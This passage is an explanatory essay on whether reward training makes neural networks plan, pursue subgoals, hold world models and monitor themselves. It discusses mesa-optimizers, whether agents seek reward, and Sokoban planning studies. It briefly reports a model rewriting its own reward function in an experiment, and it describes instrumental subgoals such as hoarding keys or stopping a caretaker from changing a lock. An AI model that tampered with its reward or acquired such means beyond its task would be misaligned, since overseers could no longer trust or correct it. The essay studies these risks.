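# Why training for reward may produce planning, subgoals and self-monitoring, and how far they carry over

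## What would it mean for reward to favour planning and self-monitoring?

In reinforcement learning, a computer program attempts a task and an automatic check or a human judge gives the result a numerical score, called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the program so that whatever preceded a high reward becomes more likely. Engineers have used this method to train programs that play board games, steer robots and, more recently, write text and computer code. Often nobody tells the program how to do the task. The reward depends on the result, and many methods of reaching it would score equally well.

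People who solve hard problems usually plan several steps ahead, break the problem into parts, try something new when an approach fails, and notice when they have lost track of what they were doing. If these habits also raise a program's score, training on the score alone might instil them even though no one asked for them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, have taken this argument furthest. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) gives a version of it in machine-learning terms. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes Soares's version and his own doubts about it in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023).

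### How reward changes a policy

In a small standard test called DoorKey, a simulated robot on a grid has to pick up a key, unlock a door in a wall and reach a green square on the far side. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a version in which the robot receives no reward for picking up the key or opening the door. It receives $1 - 0.9\,t/t_{max}$ when it reaches the square, where $t$ is the number of steps it took and $t_{max}$ is the most it may take. Reward given only for the final result is called outcome reward. An episode is one attempt, from the start to the last reward that counts towards it.

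The robot's policy is the rule, held in the weights of a neural network, that turns what the robot sees into a probability for each possible move. Training repeats a short loop, which OpenAI's *Part 3: Intro to Policy Optimization* lays out in code: run the current policy for a number of episodes, then change the weights once, then start again. Because the policy draws its moves at random according to those probabilities, the episodes differ, and some go better than others. The basic formula for the change, as Ma, in *CS229 Lecture notes*, derives it for a Stanford course, is

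$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim P_\theta}\left[\left(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right) f(\tau)\right]$$

- $\theta$ stands for the weights, and $J(\theta)$ for the average total reward that a policy with those weights earns.
- $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient: the direction in which to nudge the weights so that the quantity after it rises fastest.
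- $\tau$ is one episode, $P_\theta$ is the spread of episodes that the policy produces, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them.
- $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the move the robot made there, and $T$ is the number of steps.
- $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gave to that move in that situation.
- $f(\tau)$ is the total reward of the episode.

For each episode, the training algorithm finds the adjustment that would make the episode's moves more probable, multiplies it by the reward, and then averages the results across episodes. Suppose the limit is 100 steps. An episode that reaches the square in 20 steps scores 0.82, one that takes 60 steps scores 0.46, and one that never arrives scores 0. In practice, engineers subtract a baseline from the reward before multiplying. The baseline is roughly the expected score, and subtracting it makes the updates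 vary less without changing their average. With a baseline of 0.40, the three episodes are weighted +0.42, +0.06 and −0.40, so the moves in the quick episode become much more likely and those in the failed one less likely.

This way of assigning credit is imprecise. If the robot spun round pointlessly during its quick episode, the spin gets the same credit as picking up the key, since the only reward came after both. The error averages out over many episodes because spinning wastes steps and so appears more often in slow and failed attempts.

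The formula also contains no description of the room. Ma shows that the terms for how the world responds to each move drop out because they do not depend on the weights. The procedure therefore does not have to include the fact that keys open doors, and if any part of the trained system predicts this, it is the policy.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, treats this result as the foundation of almost all methods that optimise a policy directly. The result also applies to language models. In *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), an episode is one written response to one prompt, and the reward is that response's score. A maths problem with a checkable answer replaces the green square.

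### Four capacities in one locked room

Foresighted planning means choosing a move for what it will lead to several steps later. The robot leaves the door to get the key because some part of its network predicts that having the key will let it open the door. Means-end reasoning is choosing an action because one predicts it will bring about a wanted result, and a world model is the internal representation used to make that prediction. Ngo and colleagues count a policy as planning towards internally represented goals if it represents outcomes it could influence, represents which courses of action would lead to them, and consistently uses both to steer towards some favoured outcomes. A single network could meet this definition without a separate planning module. A robot that heads for anything key-shaped because doing so was rewarded before would not meet it. It follows a heuristic, a rule that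 picks actions without fully working out their consequences. On an ordinary DoorKey grid, an observer could hardly tell this robot from a planner.

Subgoal decomposition means treating "hold the key" as a problem in its own right. If a crate blocks the way to the key, "move the crate" becomes a goal beneath that one. Subgoal recursion means applying the same problem-solving method at each level. In *The Road to Wanting*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a beaver does something like this when it goes from a broad aim, such as stopping a leak, to "add twigs here" and then to muscle movements.

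The robot would show that it could invent strategies if it used a stick to hook the key out from behind a grating, an obstacle it had never met in training. Yudkowsky and Soares describe how the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved a digger wasp's cricket a few inches each time she went down to inspect her burrow. She dragged it back and inspected again, some forty times. A wasp in another colony of the same species caught on after two or three rounds and took the cricket straight in. They concede that a slightly less rigid set of reflexes might explain the second wasp's behaviour, and the same doubt would apply to the robot's use of the stick.

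The last of the four is knowledge of one's own confusion. This is a form of metacognition, which means monitoring one's own thinking, including how likely it is to be wrong, and changing course accordingly. If the robot turns the key and the door stays shut, a robot without metacognition may keep turning the key. One with metacognition detects that its prediction failed, relies less on its picture of the room, and spends a few steps looking for a second key. Being unsure which key fits is ordinary uncertainty about the room, and it becomes metacognition when the robot also keeps track of how far to rely on its own estimate. Ngo and colleagues note that a language model trained to answer questions benefits from "knowing what it knows" when the reward depends on well-calibrated answers.

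### Useful, strengthened, pursued

The claim that reward favours planning can mean that planning raises the score on some task, that training on the score makes planning more frequent, or that the trained model plans to pursue a goal. Writers tend to switch between these meanings, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

Fetching the key raises reward in DoorKey, a fact about the task that anyone can check by comparing scores. The claim that training strengthens key-fetching is about the training procedure, and we can check it by comparing the policy early and late in training. This pressure towards key-fetching is a training incentive, and it exists whether or not the model has any notion of reward. Testing whether the robot fetches the key *for* something requires changing the situation. For example, we could leave the door open and put the key in a far corner. A robot that fetched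 the key only as a means of opening the door would walk straight through, while one with a plain key-fetching habit would go to the corner first.

Langosco and colleagues (2022) ran a similar experiment, which Ngo and colleagues recount. Opening boxes earned reward, and each box used up a key. During training there were more boxes than keys, so collecting keys was useful and training strengthened that behaviour. When the experimenters then provided more keys than boxes, the policy kept competently collecting keys, even though most of them were no longer useful for opening boxes.

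### From useful to strengthened

A toy case shows what has to hold before a useful habit grows. Let a policy show some habit with probability $p$, earning $A$ on average when it does and $B$ when it does not. Let a single weight $z$ set that probability through $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, a common way for a network to turn a number into a probability. Average reward is then $pA + (1-p)B$, and its slope as $z$ changes, which is the policy gradient for this one weight, is

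$$p\,(1-p)\,(A-B).$$

Training strengthens the habit when this quantity is above zero, and faster the larger it is.

The toy case assumes that some setting of the weights produces the habit, which is not always true. In a task related to DoorKey, the robot must open a red door before a blue one, and it cannot see the door behind it. A network with no memory cannot track whether it has already opened the red door, however strongly the reward depends on this. Planning and metacognition require more of a network than remembering whether a door has been opened. Ngo and colleagues therefore base their expectation of planning partly on a forecast that engineers will increasingly choose network designs expressive enough to support it.

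The habit must also sometimes occur by chance, or $p$ is zero and so is the update. With $A - B$ at 0.5, a habit that appears in one episode in a hundred gets an update of about 0.005, against 0.125 for one that appears in half of them. *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes DoorKey as hard for this reason, since the reward is very sparse and the robot must complete several subgoals in sequence to earn it. If no episode ends on the green square, every score is zero and the policy learns nothing. Designers can avoid this by rewarding progress. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) adds 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.4 for unlocking the door and 0.01 for each square the robot moves towards whichever comes next. But then the designers have chosen the subgoals themselves, so a robot that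 goes from key to door to square is poor evidence that outcome reward produces subgoals. Language models have an advantage because they have already learned to imitate human writing, which is full of plans and of people admitting that they are stuck, so for them $p$ is above zero before any reward arrives.

For reward to favour planning or self-monitoring, the habit has to gain more reward than it loses. With a limit of 100 steps, each step lowers the robot's reward for success by 0.009. Suppose the robot reaches the square in 20 steps half the time and otherwise fails, for an average reward of 0.41. Stopping for five steps to look around lowers the reward for success to 0.775, so the pause raises the average only if it lifts the success rate to about 53 per cent or more. Calculation inside the network uses no steps, but it does occupy weights that could have served another purpose.

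Finally, there must be no simpler substitute for planning. $B$ is what the policy earns by the next best thing it can do, which may be very good. If the key and the door never move, a memorised string of moves earns as much as any planner, so $A - B$ is zero and training does not favour the planner. Even when they do move, "go to the key, then the door, then the green square" will get a robot through nearly every grid. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a driver who has memorised turns with one who has learned the street map and can plot a route between new points. They argue that the more routes the driver needs, the worse memorising does, and the more it matters which of the two a network can store more compactly.

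Most weights in a real network serve several habits at once. So a habit may also grow because it shares weights with something that earns reward, or shrink because a change made for another purpose damaged it. The four conditions describe the direct pressure on a habit, and these side effects can add to that pressure or work against it.

### From strengthened to pursued

If the robot passes the open-door test, the key really was a means to something. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a training procedure that maximises reward need not produce an agent that seeks it. He wrote that "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", meaning that it strengthens the computations that led to it. In the robot, those may have been about keys and doors and never about reward. Turner reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that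 reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without reward. Suppose a switch in the corner of the room sets the score to 1 and leaves the door locked. If the robot has never pressed the switch, training has not strengthened switch-pressing, and learning what the switch does would not by itself give the robot a motive to press it.

Turner argues that selecting for high reward selects equally strongly for anything that always comes with reward, so training need not produce agents that seek reward. If the robot gets reward only for reaching the square, and the square is the only green thing in the room, then training favours agents that seek the square, and agents that seek green things, exactly as much as agents that seek reward. He adds that evolution selected for the spread of genes but produced people who care about many other things.

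He limits the claim to methods that adjust a policy directly from its scores, like those described above. The writer Gwern objected that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms, as recorded in the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*. The objection has force for systems that search through possible actions using an explicit estimate of reward, because they choose actions by their predicted reward.

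On his website, TurnTrout, Turner later withdrew one of the original essay's arguments, that a system early in training would know nothing about reward and so could not come to seek it. Language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning starts, so training can strengthen thoughts about it, and he now thinks direct reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022. He still expects it not to arise spontaneously, citing an Anthropic experiment that nudged a model in stages towards rewriting its own reward function, which it did in 8 of 33,000 trials. That is one experiment on one kind of tampering, and Turner acknowledges that nobody yet has a reliable test of why a model took a given action.

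None of this is evidence against the claim that reward strengthens planning, since a robot that plans its way to green squares scores as well as one that plans its way to reward. Turner's argument limits what we can conclude about a planner's goal, and leaves open whether it has a definite goal at all. In *Learning to Want*, Yudkowsky and Soares use a less demanding, behaviourist definition of wanting. They say that an AI "wants" an outcome if it reliably steers towards it, anticipating obstacles and adapting to them, whether or not it has anything like human desire.

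### When the task has no last step

DoorKey is a bounded task. The goal is fixed, the robot has a handful of moves, and the episode stops at the green square or at the step limit. In open-ended action, the means, the duration or the goal itself is not fixed in advance. For example, someone might tell a robot in a real building to "see to it that we can always get into that room". The robot could cut a spare key, take the door off its hinges, or stop the caretaker from changing the lock. No step completes the job, and it is far from clear which of these measures the speaker would accept.

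In DoorKey, a spare key is worth nothing because nothing after the robot reaches the green square counts, and each step spent getting it lowers the reward by 0.009. Under the second instruction, a spare key is an obvious precaution. Spare keys, better tools and a thorough knowledge of the building would help with almost any long job there, so acquiring them is a convergent instrumental subgoal, meaning one that is useful for many different final goals. Training on DoorKey therefore rewards getting the key that opens the door and mildly discourages hoarding. What the robot would do in the building depends on whether it learned a heuristic about keys or a general method of finding means to ends, and its DoorKey scores may look the same either way.

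Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed over a larger version of this case in a September 2021 conversation. Ngo thought that a system trained to prove theorems could become far better at it than any human without having goals about the outside world. Yudkowsky replied that people who do not know what proving theorems takes will underestimate how much of the same reasoning goes into making tools and manipulating people. He allowed that a program might prove a single theorem somewhat beyond human reach by using a very wide range of shallow patterns, but he was not sure this would work.

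## Why might training prefer a planner to a store of habits?

Training can favour a simpler policy over a planner if both score equally well. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes two drivers, one with memorised turns and one with a street map. We can compare how simple they are by counting what each has to store.

### Counting turns and streets

In a town of 10 by 10 junctions, the memoriser has to know which way to turn at each of the 100 junctions for each of the 99 possible destinations, which makes 9,900 entries. The map-reader has to know which neighbouring junctions have a street between them. Each of the ten rows and ten columns has nine street segments, for a total of 180. The map-reader also needs a search routine, a procedure for finding a route on the map.

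| Town | Turns to store, all destinations | Turns to store, one destination | Street segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 by 5 | 600 | 24 | 40 |
| 10 by 10 | 9,900 | 99 | 180 |
| 20 by 20 | 159,600 | 399 | 760 |

The number of turns to memorise grows with the fourth power of the town's width, while the number of segments on the map grows only with its square. But the map's advantage depends on having many destinations. Someone who only ever drives home needs 99 memorised turns, fewer than the map has segments, and no search routine.

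A table entry is also smaller than a map entry. A turn has at most four values, so it takes two bits, while a segment is written as two seven-bit junction numbers and takes 14. The table therefore takes 19,800 bits and the map 2,520. The map-reader needs less storage overall as long as its search routine fits into the remaining 17,280 bits, about 2,160 characters of program text. A programmer can write such a routine in far fewer characters. Breadth-first search, for example, checks the junctions one block away, then those two blocks away, and so on until it reaches the destination.

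Now suppose the council closes one east–west street. The map-reader deletes one segment out of 180. If the memoriser's table always goes east or west first and then north or south, exactly 100 of its entries now lead into the closed street: at the street's western end, the entries for every junction further east, and at its eastern end, the entries for every junction further west. Nothing in the table connects these entries, so the memoriser may have to correct them one failed journey at a time. (A closed north–south street spoils only 10 entries directly, although repairing them means changing some at neighbouring junctions too.)

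### A rule shorter than either

Because the town in this example is so regular, a policy can reach any destination by going east or west until it is level with the destination, then north or south. This rule needs neither a table nor a map, and it works just as well in a town four times the size. A policy that found it would gain nothing by also learning the streets. So a large number of destinations favours a planner over a memorised table, but not, by itself, over a good rule of thumb.

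The rule works less well when the streets are irregular. If a river with two bridges runs through the town, a driver who always heads for the destination will often end up on the bank. Extra rules help up to a point. Adding "if the way ahead is blocked, go round by the next street" gets the driver past any single closed east–west street, but it fails if the destination is due north and the street straight ahead is closed. The driver goes one block east to get round the closure, then one block west to line up with the destination again, and repeats this for ever.

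Fabre's digger wasp, which inspected the same burrow forty times, looks much like this driver. Yudkowsky and Soares place the wasp one step above a thermostat, which keeps a house between 70°F and 74°F in all sorts of weather without predicting anything. If its thermometer sticks at 67°F, the thermostat runs the heater indefinitely. They place the beaver higher than the wasp. If the first twigs it picks up to stop a leak are rotten and break, it can perhaps learn to expect similar-looking twigs to break too, and fetch different ones. They expect people who study beavers to object that this guess understates the animal's abilities.

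The wasp is a weaker example than its fame suggests. Computer scientists long repeated an engineer's retelling that left out the second colony, where a wasp caught on. Yudkowsky and Soares include it and allow that the repetitive wasps may have been fairly flexible animals with a glitch in one situation. The ladder is a useful illustration of rigid and flexible behaviour, but it is little evidence of the mechanisms behind them.

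### Why training might favour compact solutions

The drivers are only an analogy unless the amount a policy has to store affects which policies training produces. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) gives two arguments that training could produce a network that itself searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer.

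Their first argument is about how varied the environment is. Suppose it comes in $N$ kinds of instance, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has $P$ bits of optimisation power to spend, where one bit is enough to halve the set of policies still in the running. It can spend $f(x)$ of those bits on giving the network a search ability that supplies $x$ bits afresh in every instance, and it has to divide the rest among the $N$ instances. Each instance then gets

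$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

and the model predicts that training will settle on the $x$ that makes this largest. Hubinger and colleagues leave $f$ open. If we assume that each bit of search ability costs a fixed $c$ bits of training, the total rises with $x$ exactly when $N$ is greater than $c$. With $P$ at 6,000 and $c$ at 50, adding 20 bits of search lowers the total from 150 to 145 when there are 40 kinds of instance, and raises it from 100 to about 103 when there are 60.

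The argument depends on what counts as "completely different". In the regular town, the 100 destinations count as one kind of instance because one rule serves them all. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable simplifications and admit that $N$ is somewhat vague. They also thought that, because developers of many models at the time spent far more computation on training than on use, it was generally better to do the work during training and leave the network with finely tuned heuristics. A few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, for example. Hubinger and colleagues took chess, Go and shogi as the exceptions, since the best programs for those games relied on a tree search that engineers had built in by hand.

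The other argument is about compression. For a network trained to get through one long, complicated maze, a list of every turn takes a lot of space, while a general maze-solving procedure takes little. If training prefers policies with short descriptions, it might produce a network that can solve any maze after seeing only one. Some tasks offer no such saving, such as labeling random noise, where there is nothing to compress.

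John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who defended this reasoning in 2022, uses a counting argument to explain the preference for short descriptions. If each weight is a switch, a policy that works only when $k$ of the switches are in particular positions takes up a fraction $2^{-k}$ of all possible settings. A policy that needs ten fewer switches takes up 1,024 times as much, so training is more likely to find it. If the tasks are also varied, a compact policy has to handle them with a few general parts instead of many specialized ones. Wentworth concluded that we can probably rule out a policy made of "a spread of situationally-activated computations", insofar as it is much less compact than a search with a simple objective.

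Training also has to be able to reach a compact policy. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, so it can find a planner only if the score rises more or less steadily along the way. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a large part of a search procedure may have to be in place before it raises the score at all. Each part may be useless without the others, just as a map is useless to a driver who can't read it.

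Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even small amounts of imagination and planning must help an animal, so flexible thinking can develop gradually. If it brought no advantage below human level, they say, the mouse would have kept a brain the size of a spider's and saved the energy. I find this persuasive as evidence that such a path exists for brains, but gradient descent works differently from evolution. Evolution selects DNA, which shapes the brain only indirectly, and Hubinger and colleagues point out that this forces the brain's design into a compact form. Gradient descent sets the weights directly, without that constraint.

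They also suggest that a network could learn to plan by imitating people, without mazes or maps. People plan, so a network that has to predict what they will do or write may need an internal process that resembles planning, and it could reuse that process for its own tasks. It is hard to tell how much of the planning in language models comes from imitation and how much from reward, because the models are trained to imitate people before they are trained for reward.

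### What it costs to search

A short program can be very slow. Ivan Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, gives the example of bogosort, which shuffles a list until it happens to be in order. Bogosort is probably the shortest sorting program, but it needs about 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten items. Human programmers like short programs because their own time is more valuable than the computer's. Vendrov argues that gradient descent instead favors the best approximate answer a network can compute with a fixed number of steps and a fixed amount of memory. Any steps or memory the network uses to compare candidates are unavailable for a better direct policy. He thinks the result may well be "a diffuse bundle of heuristics".

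The memoriser makes each turn with a single look-up. The map-reader's breadth-first search may have to visit nearly all 100 junctions before the first turn, and the longest trip, from corner to corner, is 18 blocks. *Searching for Search* (2022), written at the AI safety company Conjecture, explains why such a search is awkward for a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Information passes through a fixed stack of layers in one direction, which limits the number of steps the network can take for one prediction. A layer also cannot pass its results back to itself, so if a search needs the same routine several times, the network has to learn a separate copy for each use.

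If each layer extends the search by one block, the network needs 18 copies of the routine for the smaller town. Each copy must then fit in 960 bits, or 120 characters, to stay within the 17,280 bits that the map saved. That is so little space that the table might now be smaller than the map and the copies together. In the 20-by-20 town the longest trip is 38 blocks, but the limit rises to 8,040 bits per copy, so duplication matters most in small environments. It also matters less if the search runs from both ends of the route at once, which halves the number of rounds.

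The cap applies to each prediction separately. A language model that writes out its reasoning runs the whole network again for every word and can read back what it has written, so it can reuse the same weights for successive steps. Hubinger and colleagues had already noted that saving and recalling intermediate results makes search easier to learn. Vendrov's objection is therefore much weaker for models trained to reason at length before they answer, though it still applies to what the network does within a single pass.

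Vendrov's claim covers only search in the sense of evaluating a number of candidates and returning the best. He allows that gradient descent may well select for other kinds of goal-directed behaviour, including layered control systems that compare the current state with a desired one. He also expects training to favour search in domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomised mazes, where no shortcut would take less computation. His argument should therefore hold in the regular town but may not in the town with a river and closed streets.

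In the discussion below Vendrov's post, Wentworth objected to the definition and described search as any process that takes in a problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. He argues that listing actions and checking their consequences one by one is a wasteful way to search, and that people working on hard problems mostly think about subproblems, abstractions and analogies. He also argues that useful heuristics can themselves be general. For instance, in most towns a route-finder does well to start with streets that reduce the straight-line distance to the destination, whatever the destination is. It can then use a map without checking every junction. Wentworth further argues that breaking problems into subproblems favours a procedure that accepts any goal, but that argument is part of the question of when subgoals are useful.

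Vendrov replied that he would call such human reasoning "not very search-like", since people evaluate perhaps a few dozen possibilities directly. A good part of the dispute is therefore about what counts as "search". Means-end reasoning does not require many candidates, so Vendrov gives good reason to doubt that networks learn brute-force search, but less reason to doubt that they learn to predict consequences and act on the predictions.

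Researchers still disagree about whether gradient descent favours short descriptions at all. Vendrov thinks it favours functions with a small norm, a mathematical measure of size, and these need not have short descriptions. His counterexample is a network consisting of a single square grid of numbers. Generally, no description of what this network does is shorter than the grid itself. Hubinger and colleagues were themselves unsure how strongly realistic training procedures would select for search, and they expected that any pressure to finish quickly would favour heuristics worked out in advance.

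If training only weakly favors short descriptions, a network with billions of weights has room for an enormous number of overlapping habits. Each might cover a small range of situations, but together they could cover nearly every case the network meets. Vendrov gives the example of AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft at a very high level and, he thinks, very probably does so without weighing many possibilities before it acts. One commenter doubted that heuristics could get anyone as far as building a steam engine without a long history of trial and error behind them. Another expected networks to combine heuristics with search, learning a great many heuristics and using them to search more efficiently, and Vendrov agreed that search is a matter of degree.

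### What a capable policy has to know

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that a machine doesn't need an internal model of the world if it keeps looking and reacting, because the world is its own best model. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) set out to prove that an agent that is good at enough different goals must have an internal model.

The proof assumes a world with a finite number of states, in which the agent can see the current state completely, can get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions. The probability of each outcome of an action in a given state never changes. The agent receives a goal and always acts the same way given the same goal and history. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the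 number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1 - \delta$ times the best chance any policy could achieve.

The theorem states that the agent's policy then fixes an estimate $\hat{P}$ of the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, and that the error is at most

$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

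For an action that works half the time and an agent with $\delta$ at 0.1, the bound is 0.37 for goals of depth 5, 0.11 for depth 50 and 0.03 for depth 500. With $\delta$ at 0.9, the agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy, but the bound at depth 500 is still about 0.10. So an agent that meets even this low standard on very long tasks must have learned a good deal about its world. The guarantee is weaker for rare events. With $P$ at 0.01, depth 50 and $\delta$ at 0.1, the bound is 0.02, twice the probability itself, so the agent might know nothing about that event.

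The proof uses the agent's choices to estimate how its environment behaves. Suppose the town has a drawbridge that is passable on some unknown fraction of visits. We give the driver a goal with two ways to succeed: over the next 100 visits to the bridge, find it passable at most $r$ times, or find it passable more than $r$ times. The driver's first move commits the driver to one of these bets. A perfect driver bets on more than $r$ when $r$ is low, and switches to the other bet as $r$ rises. If the switch happens at $r = 30$, the bridge is passable about 30 per cent of the time. An imperfect driver may switch somewhat early or late, but the bound above limits the resulting error in the estimate.

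The result depends on the goals taking more than one step. Richens and colleagues also show that if an agent only has to maximize its chance of bringing about an immediate outcome, its policy contains no useful information about the probabilities. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work.

They tested the method on a randomly generated world of 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. But the model they recovered still had a low average error, which shrank as the agents mastered deeper goals. A world this small is far from the settings people worry about, but the result suggests that the assumption is stricter than necessary.

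*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the whole state. This removes the original proof's two least realistic restrictions. For agents that act partly at random, $\delta$ must be below one half, and the recovered model is less accurate. The paper also shows that goals offering a choice between just two sequences are enough for the proof, so the agent can be much less general than the original version required.

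Richens and colleagues prove that a capable agent contains the information in a world model, but they state that they have not shown that the agent uses it to plan. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains language models to simulate an agent's surroundings, cites their theorem as establishing that general-purpose agents need world models. The term has come to cover many things, though, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that even a policy can count as containing a model implicitly.

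We can recover the whole street map from the memoriser's table, even though the memoriser has never planned a route. For each pair of neighbouring junctions, we look up the turn for getting from one to the other. If it points straight at the neighbour, there is a street between them, and if it points elsewhere there is none. After 180 look-ups the map is complete. The table passes the test as easily as the map-reader does, because the theorem concerns only what a policy determines. It does not show how the policy works, or that anything inside it makes predictions.

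The theorem counts more strongly against short rules of thumb. The rule of heading for the destination can be short and still work everywhere in a regular town, because the town itself has a short description. In a town full of closed streets and one-way systems, a policy that does well on every goal has to encode those irregularities in some form, so it cannot be much shorter than the map. That leaves the map-reader, the memoriser and large bundles of heuristics. Which of these training produces depends on how strongly it favours compact solutions and how much computation search requires. The theorem does not apply to policies trained on one narrow task, such as the DoorKey robot's, because they do well on too few goals.

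The drivers differ in how they respond to new information. Deleting one segment from the map-reader's mental map would change every route that used it at once, whereas changing one entry in the memoriser's table would alter one turn for one destination. Researchers can run a similar test on a trained network by altering what it represents about its surroundings and checking whether its choices change together, as some have done with networks trained on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

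## Do networks trained by reward plan ahead?

The best-studied case is Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small warehouse. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. If that corner is not a target, the player can no longer finish the level. Most researchers use a version with an eight-by-eight playing area, four boxes and four targets. The level ends when every box is on a target or after 120 steps.

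Guez, Mirza and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained a network to play Sokoban in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). The network earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it put on a target, and lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues repeated the training with a penalty of 0.1 per step in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). With that penalty, solving a four-box level in 30 steps earns 10 + 4 − 3 = 11 points. A player who puts three boxes on targets but gets the fourth stuck, and uses 120 steps, scores 3 − 12 = −9. One careless push can therefore lose 20 points, while pausing for six steps loses 0.6, or more if training discounts later rewards.

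The network gets a point for each box it puts in place, so it is rewarded for a subgoal that the designers chose and not only for the final outcome. But the designers did not specify which box to move first or by which route. On some levels, getting the first point the quickest way makes the level impossible to finish.

### A network without a planning module

Earlier programs for such puzzles often had built-in planning components, such as a search tree or a simulator of future moves. Guez and colleagues left these out. They also used model-free training, so the network had no separate model of the game's rules to use before moving. Its memory is laid out like the board. Each square has its own set of numbers, which the network updates mainly from the numbers at that square and its neighbours. The memory has three layers. The network runs through all of them three times before each move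 and keeps its memory from one move to the next. Every round uses the same weights, so a search could reuse one routine, whereas in a single pass through a transformer it would need a new copy of the routine for each repetition.

Guez and colleagues judged the network by its behaviour. They asked whether it coped with levels it had never met, learned from little data, and did better with more time. Their comparison on new levels from the easiest set included several networks with structures designed for planning:

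| Network | Structure designed for planning | Solved after 20 million training steps | Solved after 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guez and colleagues' network | None | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | None | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | None | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | Simulates future moves | 21% | 84% |
| ATreeC | Search tree | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | Repeated value calculation | 12% | 56% |

A high score on these levels is weak evidence of planning, because the ResNet, a standard image-processing design that carries nothing over from one move to the next, solved 96 per cent of them. The tests of generalisation are more informative. When training used only 10,000 levels, the full network's success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels. The gap was 33.5 points for a smaller version with one layer and one round per move. With seven boxes instead of the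 four used in training, the full network's performance fell by only 3.5 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for I2A in the same test.

Guez and colleagues then forced the trained network to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. It received the same picture of the board at each step, so it gained no new information, yet its success rate on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5 per cent. A table of fixed responses should not improve from seeing the same board again. But the extra steps might help without any planning, because each update draws mostly on neighbouring squares and information may need several updates to cross the board.

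Reward alone was also not enough. Guez and colleagues used the same reward to train a network with an ordinary memory that was not laid out like the board. It solved 74 per cent of the easy levels, and networks of this type did not improve with extra time.

### Pausing before a push

Taufeeque and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, found that six extra steps raised their network's success rate by 4.7 per cent, with a larger gain on levels with long solutions. On levels that the network solved only with the extra steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them. *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), a shorter account of the work, adds that the extra time delayed the first three boxes but got the fourth onto its target sooner. The extra steps seem to help mainly by preventing a greedy first push.

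The trained network also pauses without being forced to. On some levels, the player walks in a circle back to the same square without touching a box, although each step reduces the reward by 0.1. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing, and they collected 13,702 such cycles on medium-difficulty levels. Most began within the first five steps, before the network had committed to a push.

Their tests count against the idea that pacing is a useless habit that training never removed. Forcing the network to stand still for six steps at the start eliminated about 75 per cent of the early cycles. They also replaced individual cycles with forced pauses of the same length. In at least 60 per cent of levels, the network then followed the same path as it had after the cycle for 30 steps or more, about the length of a typical solution.

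In the most convincing test, Taufeeque and colleagues changed the reward. They trained new networks that could choose to stand still, with a penalty of between 0.05 and 0.1 a step, while the penalty for a move stayed at 0.1. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more often the networks stood still instead of walking in circles. The total number of idle steps stayed roughly the same. The share of levels solved fell from 70 to 60 per cent, which Taufeeque and colleagues describe as similar performance, though the difference is not trivial. They also accept that some cycles are accidental. Still, the result is good evidence that training strengthened pausing because it allows more computation.

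Taufeeque and colleagues found that most of the benefit of extra time, given as eight forced pauses, appeared within the first 70 million of the network's two billion training steps. The benefit grew a little more until about 200 million steps, then held steady on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones. The researchers speculate that the network had by then learned when to pause on medium levels without help, so forced pauses added less.

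### Reading planned moves out of the network

A gain from extra time shows that something useful happens during the pause, but not what it is. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside a network of the same design. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to guide its actions.

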